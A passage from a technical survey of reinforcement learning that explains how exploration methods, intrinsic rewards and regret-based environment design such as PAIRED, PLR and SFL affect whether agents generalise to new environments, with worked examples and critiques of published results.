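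They also tested EDE's exploration in Crafter, an open-world survival game that generates a new world for every episode. After a million steps, it scored 11.7%, compared with 4.3% for Rainbow, the agent they modified, and 10.0% for DreamerV2. An agent with a specialised network scored 12.1%. As they point out, Crafter doesn't test generalisation to new environments, because the supply of training worlds is practically infinite.

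Removing parts of EDE shows that the kind of uncertainty matters. An agent that explored using its total uncertainty, both epistemic and aleatoric, did significantly worse than one that used only the epistemic part. Two agents that added ensembles to DQN without separating the two kinds did worse than DQN alone. An agent guided by total uncertainty will keep returning to images that several levels share, much as it would to a noisy television.

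Exploration has since helped on Procgen. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* describes a 2024 method by Jesson and colleagues that improved generalisation there, though exploration was only one of its components.

### Has the agent generalised, or covered the test?

One objection to the grid experiment is that an agent could pass the test without generalising. The agent could reach the test's starting square during training, so it could pass by memorising the best action in each of the 24 squares.

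Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2024) make this objection precise in *Explore-Go*. They call a state reachable if some policy has a non-zero chance of encountering it in training, and unreachable otherwise. They study contexts that differ only in their starting state, so a context is reachable if its starting state is. An agent that acts perfectly in every reachable state will act perfectly in every reachable context, even if it has memorised all those states. A context is unreachable if, for example, its background is a colour the agent has never seen and no action can change that colour. The agent then has to generalise, and it isn't obvious why more practice on the old backgrounds would help.

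They argue that exploration can stop an agent from relying on a false cue. They built a small cross-shaped world with the goal in the centre. In each of the four training contexts, the agent starts at the end of a different arm and the background is a different colour. An agent that takes the shortest route always moves down on a blue background, and in a different direction on each of the other colours. The colour therefore predicts the right action perfectly, so the agent can ignore its position.

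The colour cue fails as soon as the agent leaves the shortest route. The agent can step from the end of one arm to the end of the next, and if the background is blue, it must then move in a different direction to reach the goal. Once it has trained on every reachable state, it has seen each colour with each of the four actions as the correct one, so colour no longer helps predict the correct action, which depends only on position.

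This resembles data augmentation, in which a designer adds altered copies of training examples, such as the same photograph in different colours, so that a network learns to ignore the alteration. Here the agent produces the copies by exploring, so the designer doesn't have to know in advance that colour is irrelevant.

Wider exploration removes a weakness of domain randomisation, but only where the agent can reach exceptions to the false cue. In the two-door rooms it can't, because the red door stays on the left however much the agent explores.

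### A phase of exploration before each episode

Explore-Go puts the idea into practice by changing where the agent starts:

1. At the beginning of each training episode, it draws a random number of steps, up to a limit K.
2. For that many steps, the agent follows a policy that explores and ignores the task's reward.
3. The agent then treats wherever it has ended up as its starting point, and trains only on what happens from there.

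EDE needs an algorithm that can learn from actions its current policy wouldn't choose. Explore-Go also works with PPO, which trains only on data from the agent's current policy.

In the cross-shaped world, ordinary PPO learned all four training contexts but didn't consistently find the goal on a white background. With up to eight random moves before each episode, it learned more slowly but reached similar training performance and did significantly better on the white background. This is good evidence that exploration can help in unreachable contexts, though the experimenters designed the world so that exploration would help.

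The results on Procgen were mixed. Weltevrede and colleagues set K to 200 and trained a separate policy to seek out unfamiliar images. On new levels, with five runs per game, they found no significant difference from PPO in 11 of the 16 games. Explore-Go seemed slightly worse in Chaser and Ninja, and better in BigFish, Plunder and StarPilot. In those last three games, other objects move even when the player doesn't, so the agent may have got a varied starting point just by letting time pass. The researchers suspect that their exploring policy was poor, which would explain the lack of improvement elsewhere. The result is therefore weak evidence against the idea, but it shows that exploration is hard to get right in varied games.

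Explore-Go did better in smaller navigation tasks. In Four Rooms, where the agent must find a goal in a grid of connected rooms, *Training on Irrelevant States* trained agents on 200 layouts and tested them on 200 others. The agent can't move walls, so it can't get from one layout to another with different doorways. Explore-Go improved the test performance of both PPO and DQN. It also helped in a first-person maze built on the game Doom, where the agent trained with four goal positions and was tested on 14. On two tasks with simulated bodies, it made little difference when the agent received exact measurements of the body, but it clearly helped on one of them when the agent received images.

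### More exploration can teach the wrong values

In Four Rooms, the agent that explored most didn't generalise best. To test one part of EDE on its own, the experimenters gave each copy of a DQN agent a different exploration weight, along with a count-based bonus. This agent covered more of the environment than Explore-Go but did worse on new layouts, and its value estimates were less accurate.

This is because the target for each step includes the agent's own estimate of the next state's value. Suppose an agent enters a side room and immediately leaves. If the best action from that room is really worth 0.8, but the agent has never tried it and estimates 0.1, it will wrongly learn from this new experience that entering the room is nearly worthless. Fitting wrong values as well as right ones may force the network to rely on accidental combinations of features, which could hurt its performance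 in a new context.

Explore-Go avoids some of this by having the agent pursue the goal from the side room, so that it learns the room's value. When the experimenters also trained the agent on the steps from the exploration phase, its value estimates became less accurate and its test performance fell. They say these results don't fully isolate the trade-off between coverage and accuracy, since the methods differ in other ways.

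Only one agent in these tests, DreamerV2 in the Crafter comparison, learned a world model. *Before We Adapt* (2026) notes that earlier studies of zero-shot generalisation also mainly concern agents without one. A world model might benefit more from wider exploration because it learns to predict the next observation, which the agent then sees, so the training target is correct even if the agent chose the action at random.

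### What does a monitor add?

If random moves before each episode are enough to prevent over-specialisation, the agent doesn't need an internal signal to trigger exploration. In the cross-shaped world, nothing detected that the agent was relying on colour. The designer made it leave its usual route from time to time, and the false cue stopped working.

In larger environments, however, a signal that marks unfamiliar places can help the agent explore much further than random moves can. Jiang and colleagues tried a version of QR-DQN that explores by repeating a random action for a random number of steps. On Procgen, it was only marginally better than ordinary QR-DQN and significantly worse than EDE, which uses such a signal. They suggest that the agent wasted time on states it had already explored well.

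EDE and that agent differ in other ways besides the signal, so it is better to compare EDE with versions of itself that have parts removed. Giving each copy a different amount of exploration, without the uncertainty bonus, worked less well than using the bonus alone, and using both worked best. The signal therefore seems to provide a benefit beyond that of varying the amount of exploration. A stricter test would give a second agent the same amount of exploration at the same moments but choose its direction without the signal, much as Yu and colleagues gave some of their agents rewards copied from a bored one.

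A designer can also schedule exploration in advance and use a signal only to decide where the agent explores. In Four Rooms, Explore-Go explores at the start of every episode, regardless of what the agent has learned, and uses counts of past visits to choose where to go. This helps keep the agent from stopping too soon, which can happen when exploration depends only on a monitor and the agent's models all agree. The counts record where the agent has been, but they don't show whether its model is over-specialised.

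### The costs of exploring

With K at 50, as for DQN in Four Rooms, an Explore-Go agent spends an average of 25 steps per episode exploring and never trains on them. If it then needed 15 steps to reach the goal, it would learn from only 15 of every 40 steps. The published comparisons count all these steps, so Explore-Go achieved its gains with less training data. When the exploring policy is poor, as it may have been in Procgen, the agent loses this data and gains little in return. EDE also takes about 2.5 times as long per training step as QR-DQN. Using three heads instead of five would cut this to about 1.7 times, with comparable scores.

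Exploring can also do damage. In the grid formula, an action the agent has never tried has an infinite bonus, so the agent will try every action in any square it keeps returning to. In a simulation, the agent loses 0.04 points by doing this, but a robot at the top of a staircase would try stepping off it. A designer can forbid certain actions or let the agent explore only in a simulator, but what the agent learns about stairs in a simulator is only as accurate as the simulator's model of them.

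Finally, a network has limited capacity. Weltevrede and colleagues point out that for an agent with a single unchanging task, learning about states off the best route is wasted effort and may take capacity away from the states that matter. The same can happen to an agent preparing for new contexts if it explores places that none of them will involve. A delivery robot could learn every storeroom in a warehouse and get worse at navigating the aisles it uses every day. The Four Rooms experiments give little evidence of how serious this is, because the researchers chose a network large enough to solve many tasks of that kind.

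## Which intrinsic rewards build models that transfer

A world model can be useful for more tasks than the policies and value estimates that most of these exploring agents learned. A robot that has learned what happens when it pushes a kettle can use that knowledge whether its task is to move the kettle or to avoid spilling it. But the model is reliable only where the agent has gathered experience, and when the agent has no task, its intrinsic reward determines where that is.

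### Three families

Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, sort intrinsic rewards into three families: curiosity, entropy and competence.

Curiosity rewards depend on the agent's predictions. The simplest is prediction error, and learning progress also belongs here. Another is disagreement between several models:

r_curiosity = average over features of [variance over models of the predicted next state]

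Entropy rewards depend on where the agent has been. They encourage it to visit all states equally often, including those it can already predict. If the agent can count its visits, N(s), to each state:

r_entropy = −log [N(s) / total visits]

A state that accounts for half of the agent's visits earns a reward of 0.69, and one that accounts for 1% earns 4.61. Agents that take images as input often measure the distance to the most similar earlier states instead, much as ExpGen's exploring policy does.

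Competence rewards depend on how much the agent can control. The best known is empowerment:

r_competence = max I(A; S′ | s)

The mutual information I measures how much knowing the action A reduces uncertainty about the next state S′. The maximum is over all ways of choosing between the actions. In the middle of an empty grid, four moves lead to four different squares, so empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. In a corner, two of the moves leave the agent where it is, so there are only three distinct outcomes and empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. On ice so slippery that the choice of move has no effect on where the agent ends up, empowerment is zero.

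Other competence rewards train distinguishable skills. The agent is given a random label at the start of an episode and gets more reward if a second network can predict the label from the states the agent visits.

### Twenty-four rewards in one agent

Keller and colleagues built 24 intrinsic rewards into DreamerV3: nine curiosity rewards, four entropy rewards and 11 competence rewards. The agent has one policy that explores using only the intrinsic reward, and another that learns the task by practising in sequences the world model generates. Neither the intrinsic reward nor the task reward trains the world model directly during this phase, so an intrinsic reward can improve the model only by leading the agent to better experience.

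The researchers also compared three ways of learning a representation. DreamerV3 reconstructs the current image, NE-Dreamer predicts the features of the next image, and R2-Dreamer matches its internal state to the features of the current image.

They call a test zero-shot if the agent hasn't yet collected any experience while trying to do the task. The label is slightly generous, because the agent observes the task's reward during exploration and learns to predict it.

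On the 25 tasks of the DeepMind Control Suite, the agents explored for a million steps using measurements of the simulated body instead of images. Many then matched an agent trained on the task itself. Craftax, a fast version of the survival game Crafter, was much harder, and the best agent reached 51% of the task-trained agent's score after 5 million steps of exploration. Plain prediction error did especially well there, while many entropy and competence rewards were no better than random exploration. Keller and colleagues suspect that competence rewards struggle with images because they rely on estimating mutual information, which is hard with so many pixels.

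### From standing to running

For a test of transfer, the researchers used Walker, a simulated two-legged body. Every agent collected its experience in the environment for standing up, then used its world model to learn to stand, walk and run in imagination. The comparison was with an agent that had collected its experience while learning to stand:

gain = 100 × (agent's score − score from the standing agent's experience) / score of an agent trained on the task

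Suppose an agent scores 300 at running, while the standing agent's experience yields a score of only 100. An agent trained to run scores about 553, so the 200-point gain is 36% of that agent's score.

Curiosity gave the best results overall, and the strongest agents matched or nearly matched task-trained ones. The best representation depended on the input. Reconstructing images worked well when the agent saw images, while R2-Dreamer could transfer strongly from body measurements. Competence rewards did much worse with images.

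This is good evidence that intrinsic rewards help against one cause of over-specialisation, visiting too few states. An agent that practises standing gets little experience of a running stride. However, the body, the floor and the physics are the same in all three tasks, so the test changes the agent's task without changing the context.

Transfer was less consistent in RoboKitchen, where a robot arm explored a fixed kitchen whose original task was to move a kettle. Random network distillation (RND) is a curiosity reward based on errors in predicting the output of a fixed random network, which are larger for unfamiliar inputs. It led to success on the microwave task every time. But no intrinsic reward led to success with the hinged cabinet, and only one led to any success with the bottom burner, with a 20% success rate.

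### Never Give Up in Craftax

Keller and colleagues also measured how fast an agent learned once it could practise the task. They kept its world model and stored experience, but replaced the task policy and reward predictor with fresh ones. In Craftax, the best reward was Never Give Up, which multiplies two kinds of novelty:

r = (novelty within the episode) × (novelty over the agent's lifetime)

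The first factor compares the current situation with recent ones, and the second is RND's prediction error. The agent therefore gets the most reward in situations that are new by both measures.

After 500,000 steps of practice, this agent scored 15.8, compared with 5.9 for an agent that started from scratch. The second agent needed about 3.11 million steps to reach 15.8, or 6.2 times as many. That ratio leaves out the first agent's 5 million steps of exploration, which bring its total to 5.5 million, more than the second agent needed. If the first agent could reuse its model for a second task with the same savings, exploring first would take fewer steps overall, 6.0 million compared with 6.2 million for learning both tasks from scratch.

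The researchers think Never Give Up suits Craftax because it supplies a memory that the world model lacks. Progress in the game builds on earlier steps, such as gathering materials for a stone pickaxe. This explanation is doubtful, because the exploring policy trains on imagined sequences of only 15 steps, and the reward's episodic memory covers only the current sequence. That memory holds no record of where the agent found stone 200 steps ago. The lifetime factor may account for much of the benefit, since RND, which uses that factor alone, was only slightly worse on average.

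### Is curiosity the best family?

The averages below cover nine combinations of environment, input and representation. Each gain is the improvement over starting from scratch, as a percentage of a task-trained agent's score.

| Reward | Family | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Proto-RL | Entropy | 25.8% |
| Never Give Up | Curiosity | 23.8% |
| RND | Curiosity | 20.1% |
| Disagreement | Curiosity | 19.8% |
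| Plain prediction error | Curiosity | 17.7% |
| Prediction error in specially learned features (ICM) | Curiosity | 12.8% |
| Variant of APT | Entropy | −1.7% |

An entropy reward has the highest of these averages. Proto-RL and the APT variant both reward distance from earlier states, but they measure that distance in different learned features. The choice of features can matter more than the reward family.

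Keller and colleagues put curiosity first partly because of a summary score. They ranked all 24 rewards in six settings, on a scale from 0 to 100, and averaged the scores of the four best rewards in each family. Curiosity scored 83, entropy 65 and competence 53.

This method favours larger families. Curiosity's four rewards were the best of nine candidates, while entropy had only four candidates. If rank were unrelated to family and each reward kept the same rank in every setting, the best four of nine would average about 77, and a family's only four would average 50. The number of candidates alone could therefore explain curiosity's lead over entropy on this score, but not its lead over competence, which had 11 candidates and came last. Curiosity also led when the researchers compared whole families on the 25 control tasks, so its advantage over entropy may well be real, but the summary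 score is weak evidence for it.

### Too much practice in imagination

A task policy can over-specialise to the world model it trains in. Keller and colleagues varied how many updates the policy received in the world model before it started training in the real environment. In Walker with image inputs, increasing the updates from 5,000 to 50,000 and then to 500,000 improved the policy's performance both before and after that training.

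In Craftax, the first increase improved the agent's initial performance but worsened its performance after real practice. The second increase did not improve initial performance further and made later performance much worse.

The researchers attribute this to gaps in the world model, which may predict familiar situations well but the next stages of the game badly. If so, longer practice makes the policy more specialised to what the model already covers. Another possibility is that long training on a fixed set of experiences makes the policy's network less able to learn, as Nikishin and colleagues found with SAC.

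The comparison at 500,000 updates is also confounded by a difference in training. The policies with 5,000 and 50,000 updates started fresh and trained in a frozen world model, while those with 500,000 had trained alongside the model throughout exploration. Even so, the drop between 5,000 and 50,000 updates is a reason for designers to be wary of judging a world model by the agent's first attempt at a task.

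### Grid worlds with new layouts

Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu (2025), in *From Curiosity to Competence*, changed the environment. They first tested an agent that stored its model in a table and explored a small grid with lava, which kills the agent, and ice, on which it slips at random. An agent rewarded for information gain found the most squares but often slipped from the ice into the lava. An agent rewarded for empowerment stayed where it started and never died. An agent rewarded for the sum of the two found more squares per death than an agent given either reward alone.

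They then trained DreamerV3 agents on intrinsic rewards alone in four kinds of grid world, which were either harmful or harmless, and either deterministic or random. In the random worlds, walls or balls moved unpredictably. They tested the agents in new worlds of the same kind with different layouts or dynamics, where only the task's reward counted.

Novelty and information gain produced the models that transferred best in deterministic worlds, while empowerment did so in random ones. Combinations of information gain and empowerment generally did at least as well as either reward alone.

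Empowerment's results make sense because it rewards having many moves available. In a deterministic world, an agent in an open area has no reason to leave, so these agents settled there, away from walls and lava. Where walls or balls could block its path at any moment, the agent had to keep moving to preserve its options, so it saw more of the world.

In the harmless random worlds, the agent rewarded for information gain watched the moving walls and hardly ever reached the goal during exploration. In theory, the walls should have earned it no reward, because random events teach the agent nothing. Mantiuk and colleagues conclude that, in practice, information gain often fails to separate uncertainty that learning can reduce from uncertainty due to randomness.

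The DreamerV3 agent's reward offers a simpler explanation, because it didn't measure information gain about the world model. It was

KL[state estimated with the new image ‖ state predicted without it]

which Zollicoffer and colleagues use as a measure of surprise. Suppose a wall appears on the left or the right with equal probability, and the agent's model knows this perfectly. Before each image the model gives each side 50%, and afterwards it is certain. The reward is ln 2, or 0.69, every time, even though the model has nothing left to learn. This is the noisy television again.

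The table-based agent used a better measure, predicted information gain, which Little and Sommer (2011) developed in *Learning in embodied action-perception loops through exploration*. It is how much the next observation should change the model on average. If a step on ice has two equally likely results, and the agent estimates their probabilities from its past steps, this reward is about 0.004 after ten tries and 0.00005 after 100. But the agent learns everything about a deterministic square in one try, so the ice can remain the most rewarding place on the map for a long time, even as its reward fades.

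Little and Sommer also found a weakness in visiting states evenly. In one of their artificial worlds, the first action always had one result, the second had two possible results and the third had three. An agent that acted at random learned more slowly than one that chose the action with the highest predicted information gain, but faster than one that tried to even out its visits to states. Actions with more possible results need more tries, and counts of state visits don't reflect this.

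### Comparing policies by their evidence

The results of experiments like these depend on which tasks and layouts the experimenter picks. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) instead compares policies by the evidence they gather.

Suppose one diner reads a whole menu and another reads only the desserts. The first can write down everything the second learned, but the second can't do the same for the main courses. Similarly, policy A explores at least as well as policy B if a program can turn A's history into one that B might have produced, with the right probabilities. The program may use random numbers and may wait for A to collect more data. It has to work in every world the agent considers possible, without knowing which is the real one. The error of the best program is

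δ(A, B) = min over programs of [max over worlds of the distance between imitated and real B]

The distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two assign to the same event. If A can imitate B to any accuracy but B can't imitate A, B is strictly dominated, and an agent that follows B has missed something.

### The alarm

In their main example, a machine has an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay, or never. The agent's first action fixes how the machine behaves from then on:

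- *Inspect* tells the agent whether the alarm will ever ring, and then switches off the display.
- *Play* keeps the display on. It shows digits and colours that are partly random and partly respond to the buttons.

The agent knows the display's rules from the start, so it can learn nothing from the display. It observes the alarm whether it inspects or plays. An agent that inspects can imitate one that plays by generating the display's output from the known rules and copying what the alarm did, but an agent that plays cannot imitate one that inspects.

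Let s be the probability that a policy inspects. The error in reproducing the inspection's answer follows in three steps:

1. With probability s, the agent has the answer and makes no error.
2. With probability 1 − s, it doesn't. However long the alarm has been silent, it might ring later or never, and the agent's history is the same in both worlds.
3. The program can only guess, like a monitor in the two-door rooms. A fair guess is wrong half the time in both worlds, and any other guess does worse in one of them.

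error = s × 0 + (1 − s) × ½ = (1 − s)/2

A policy that inspects 60% of the time has an error of 0.2, and one that never inspects has an error of 0.5. Waiting longer doesn't help, because there is always a possible world in which the alarm rings even later.

Unlike the agent in the two-door rooms, this agent can take an action that reveals the information it needs. An intrinsic reward is useful if it makes the agent take that action.

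### Rewards that skip the inspection

Several standard rewards do the opposite. One gives the agent 1/√(n + 1) for an observation it has already made n times. The display shows a wider range of observations than the inspecting agent ever sees, so over 1,000 steps an agent that plays can earn at least 85, while one that inspects can earn at most about 65. Viteri and colleagues prove that over 64 steps or more, every policy that maximises this reward skips the inspection.

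A reward for surprising observations has the same result, because the display's colours are random and therefore always surprising. The surprise measure in Mantiuk and colleagues' DreamerV3 agent would probably give the display a high score too.

Empowerment also favours the display, because the buttons change the digits only while it is on. Empowerment averages (1 − s)/2 bits per step in the long run. The error happens to have the same formula, so in this environment an agent that maximises its empowerment also maximises its error.

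In two other small examples, a reward for visiting states evenly led to an error of ½, and a skill-learning reward led to an error between ¼ and ½. Every family of intrinsic rewards therefore includes some that can lead an agent away from useful evidence, even when the agent maximises them perfectly.

Information gain avoids the mistake. If the agent discounts later rewards, or counts them only up to a fixed time, the best policy always inspects. Without discounting or a time limit, every policy earns 2 bits in total, because an agent that skips the inspection still becomes almost certain, after a long enough silence, that the alarm will never ring.

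How the agent measures a change in its beliefs also matters. In another example, the agent can learn four unknown bits at once, or three of them one at a time and never the fourth:

| Measure of the change in beliefs | Four bits at once | Three bits in turn |
|---|---|---|
| Information gain | 4 | 3 |
| Total absolute change in probabilities | 1.875 | 3 |

Information gain depends on how much the agent knows at the end, while the absolute change in probabilities also rewards it for learning in several steps rather than all at once. Viteri and colleagues prove that undiscounted information gain always scores a policy higher than any policy it strictly dominates, provided there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent starts by giving each a nonzero probability.

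They also construct a score, based directly on the imitation errors, that has this property for any set of worlds, but no general algorithm can compute it. In 18 of the 22 small sets of worlds in a planning study, a simplified version of the score left a smaller error than a reward based on squared changes in beliefs. In an earlier benchmark of theirs, however, the new approach never beat that reward.

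The proofs assume that agents maximise their reward exactly and already know which worlds are possible. A real agent might press *inspect* by chance early in training and store the answer. Missing evidence also does no harm if no later task depends on it. Still, the results suggest that disagreement is safer than prediction error in a noisy environment, since Caron and colleagues showed that a suitable measure of disagreement equals expected information gain. Keller and colleagues found only a small difference between the two (19.8% and 17.7%), possibly because their environments contain few sources of endless noise.

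### Are intrinsic rewards tied to one environment?

Zhou, Mantiuk and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-centric learning*, argue that intrinsic rewards don't solve the problem of over-specialisation, because these rewards are tied to the agent's current environment. Rewards for novelty push the agent to visit all of that environment's states, and rewards for learning progress push it to improve its model of how that environment behaves. Both can make the agent overfit to the environment's details. Empowerment, which rewards the agent for gaining control over its surroundings, has the same problem. In their Minecraft example, such an agent builds a wooden fortress suited to the local forest, but the fortress is of no use when the agent moves to a desert.

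The Walker results don't contradict this. They show that an agent with an intrinsic reward can learn a less specialised model than an agent that practises a single task, but only in an environment that never changed. Craftax doesn't settle the matter either, since its worlds, like Crafter's, are new in every episode.

Mantiuk and colleagues' grid worlds are more relevant, and they partly support the criticism. Which reward transferred best depended on whether the world was random, so a designer who doesn't know whether the future environment will be random can't be sure which reward to choose. But what the agents learned did help them in new layouts, and Zisselman and colleagues' exploring policy did almost as well in new mazes as in its training mazes. Intrinsic rewards can therefore produce models that work in new places, at least when those places resemble the old ones.

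The stronger claim, that intrinsic rewards can make over-specialisation worse, remains untested. An experimenter could test it by training agents on an intrinsic reward in one environment for different lengths of time, then comparing their performance in a new one. If the criticism is right, agents trained beyond some point should perform worse in the new environment. Keller and colleagues' similar-looking finding about practice in imagination does not test this, because it concerns extra training on the task's reward, with the intrinsic exploration held constant.

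Zhou and colleagues propose that an agent should seek control over its own knowledge instead. They call this representational empowerment:

RepEmp(Z) = max I(Z′; ω | Z)

Z is the agent's library of knowledge, ω is a series of changes it could make to the library, and Z′ is the result. The score is high if the agent can predictably turn its library into many different libraries. In the paper's example, an agent learns to play melodies and stores short programs for musical patterns. It might notice that its programs for going up and down the scale are two cases of a general program for moving in either direction, which it could then adapt to a new tune.

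This might help an agent recover from a mistake. If its library held both "red opens" and "left opens", it could switch rules after finding the red door locked. But the formula rewards variety and control whether or not the resulting programs are useful. To keep the library relevant, Zhou and colleagues admit a new program only if it has already helped with a task. Any rule that happened to hold in the training rooms would pass that test, including both "red opens" and "left opens".

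## Choosing which environments to train in

The intrinsic rewards in the previous section guide an agent's actions within its current environment. An agent in the two-door rooms could maximise any of them without ever seeing the red door on the right. A signal can also be used to choose the agent's next environment instead of its next action.

Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022), in *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*, argue that exploring inside a fixed simulator changes only how often and in what order the agent has experiences the simulator could already produce. Their example is a virtual assistant that learns to shop online. It finds good deals on Amazon, so it collects more data there, gets better at using the site, and eventually visits no other. Ordinary exploration can break this loop. But if the simulator contains only today's web pages, exploring it won't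 prepare the assistant for pages with a new design.

One proposal sets three conditions for a useful training environment. The agent must have room to improve there, it must be able to learn that improvement, and the right behaviour there must not conflict with the right behaviour in other environments.

### Regret instead of difficulty

In unsupervised environment design, the designer specifies which features can vary, such as the positions of walls, and a program called the teacher chooses their settings. Each choice produces a level. The simplest teacher chooses at random, which is domain randomisation, but random walls rarely form anything like a maze. A teacher that looks for the levels where the agent scores worst has a different problem:

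| Level | Best possible return | Agent's return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Long winding corridor | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Open room | 1 | 1 | 0 |

This teacher would choose the walled-off goal, from which the agent can learn nothing. A teacher that maximises regret would choose the corridor.

### One teacher and two students

To calculate regret, the teacher needs to know the best possible return, which it usually doesn't. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, estimate it with a second student. Their method, PAIRED, works as follows:

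1. The teacher builds a level.
2. Two students, the protagonist and the antagonist, each play it several times.
3. The estimated regret is the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. The teacher and the antagonist learn to increase this number, and the protagonist learns to reduce it.

An impossible level gives the teacher no reward, because both students fail. If students get more reward for finishing faster, the teacher also has an incentive to start with easy levels. Suppose the protagonist fails in two mazes, while the antagonist scores 0.9 in the short one and 0.6 in the long one. The short maze gives the higher regret, so the teacher favours it until the protagonist can solve it, and then has to find a harder level.

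The experimenters then tested the protagonists, without further training, in mazes that people had designed. In one called Labyrinth, the protagonists succeeded in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for agents whose teacher minimised their return and 0% for agents trained on random levels. In a harder maze, the protagonists succeeded in 18% of trials and both other groups in none.

The accuracy of the estimate depends on how good the antagonist is. If both students always go to the red door, they will both fail when the left-hand door is the correct one, and the estimated regret will be zero when the true regret is 1. An ensemble whose members share a mistake has the same weakness. The estimate can also mislead in the other direction. In *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) found that in a car-racing game PAIRED often produced simple tracks that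 happened to suit the antagonist.

### Replaying and editing levels

A teacher doesn't have to learn to build levels. In the method described in *Prioritized Level Replay* (2020), or PLR, a random generator makes them, and the agent keeps a list of those with the highest scores. Before each episode, it either tries a new level or replays one from the list. The probability of replaying level i is

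P(i) = (1 − ρ) × (1/rank_i) / Σ(1/rank) + ρ × age_i / Σ(age)

where rank is the level's position by score, age is how long ago the agent last played it, and ρ sets the weight of age. For example, with ρ at 0.3:

| Level | Rank | Age | Probability of replay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 41% |
| B | 2 | 2 | 25% |
| C | 3 | 7 | 34% |

The age of a score matters because an old score was measured with an earlier policy. *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2022) explains that replaying old levels keeps their scores from drifting too far from what the current policy would earn. Newer methods still use this rule, including those in *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) and *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026).

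ACCEL, from *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022), makes small random edits to high-scoring levels. For example, it might move one wall in a maze, test the agent on the new maze, and keep it if it also scores highly. Useful levels can then gradually become more complex, which random generation alone would rarely achieve.

### The minimax-regret guarantee

All these methods aim for the policy whose worst regret on any level is as small as possible:

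π* = argmin over policies of [max over levels of regret(π, level)]

Dennis and colleagues prove that PAIRED's protagonist has this policy if training reaches a Nash equilibrium, where no player can do better by changing only its own strategy. The proof also requires the teacher and antagonist to be making the best possible joint response to the protagonist. They acknowledge that training several agents together may never reach such an equilibrium.

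Jiang, Dennis and colleagues extend the guarantee to level replay, with an odd consequence. If a regret-maximising teacher picks the level with probability p and a random generator picks it otherwise, then at equilibrium the agent's worst-case regret is within

2 × (highest return − lowest return) × (1 − p)

of the smallest possible. With returns between 0 and 1 and p at 0.5, this margin is 1. Regret can't exceed 1 anyway, so the guarantee is empty. With p at 0.9 the margin is 0.2. They therefore let the agent play new random levels only to score them, and update the policy only on replayed ones. This "robust" version of PLR learns from less data, yet it did better than the original on unfamiliar mazes and racing tracks.

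Even at equilibrium, the guarantee covers only the worst level. Suppose the levels include rooms from both the colour world and the position world, and the agent gets one try per room. When the red door is on the right, the agent cannot tell which rule applies, so it can do no better than choose each door half the time, with a regret of ½. A policy that also failed half the time in ordinary rooms, where the red door on the left always opens, would have the same worst-case regret, so the guarantee allows it. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) proposes fixing this by keeping the policy's behaviour on the worst levels, minimising regret on the remaining ones, and repeating until none are left.

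### What stands in for regret

Calculating true regret would require the best policy for every level, so PLR and ACCEL use scores based on the agent's value estimate V, its prediction of the return it will get. The original PLR score is the average size of the errors in this prediction, whether the result was better or worse than expected. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues describe two others, which they consider closer to regret:

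- Positive value loss counts only the steps where things went better than predicted.
- MaxMC is the highest return the agent has ever had on the level, minus V, averaged over the steps of the episode.

A room in which the agent makes a single choice of door shows how these scores differ. The figures are averages over many visits:

| The agent | True regret | Size of error | Positive value loss | MaxMC |
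|---|---|---|---|---|
| predicts 1 and always gets 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| predicts 0.5 and succeeds half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| predicts 1 and always gets 0, though success is possible | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The last row describes an over-specialised agent that confidently opens the wrong door. Positive value loss doesn't count outcomes that are worse than the agent predicted, and MaxMC ranks this room below one the agent has mastered. Of the three scores, only the original flags this room. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues replaced that score because it doesn't generally correspond to regret. It would also stay high in a room where the door opens at random, just as a reward for prediction error stays high in front of a noisy television.

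*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) tested the two newer scores in a simulated robot-navigation task. The researchers collected 2,500 levels, spread evenly from those a trained agent never solved to those it always solved. MaxMC rose slightly with the agent's success rate, although regret on solvable levels falls as success rises. Positive value loss was somewhat higher on levels the agent sometimes solved, but it varied so much that many mastered levels also scored highly. An agent trained on levels chosen by these scores therefore spends much of its time on levels it can already solve. The researchers suspect the cause is poor value estimates, which arise because the robot sees only part of its surroundings.

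### Learnability

They propose a score that doesn't need a value estimate. If p is the share of attempts in which the agent solves a level:

learnability = p × (1 − p)

We can read p as the chance that the agent can learn from an attempt, and 1 − p as how much the agent could still improve.

| Success rate p | Learnability | Regret, if the level is solvable |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.9 |
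| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |

Mastered and impossible levels both score zero, so the agent wastes no time on them. But a level that the agent could solve but never has solved also scores zero, even though its regret is at the maximum.

The method built on this score, Sampling For Learnability (SFL), tries the current policy on 5,000 random levels by default and keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability. For the next 50 updates, half of the training levels come from this set and half are new random ones. SFL then repeats the search.

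To test robustness, the experimenters sampled 10,000 solvable levels, found the ones on which each agent did worst, and ran the agent on those again so that bad luck in the first run didn't affect the result. In the single-robot version of the navigation task, all methods did about equally well on average, but SFL did better on the worst levels. The only method that matched it scored levels by 1 − p and chose only from levels known to be solvable, which is close to using true regret. This is good evidence that regret is a sound signal and that the usual estimates of it are poor. When impossible levels were included, the 1 − p score did badly because it always ranked those levels highest.

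SFL applies only to deterministic environments where the agent either succeeds or fails. If a coin toss decided a level's outcome, the success rate p would stay at 0.5 and the level would keep the maximum score forever.

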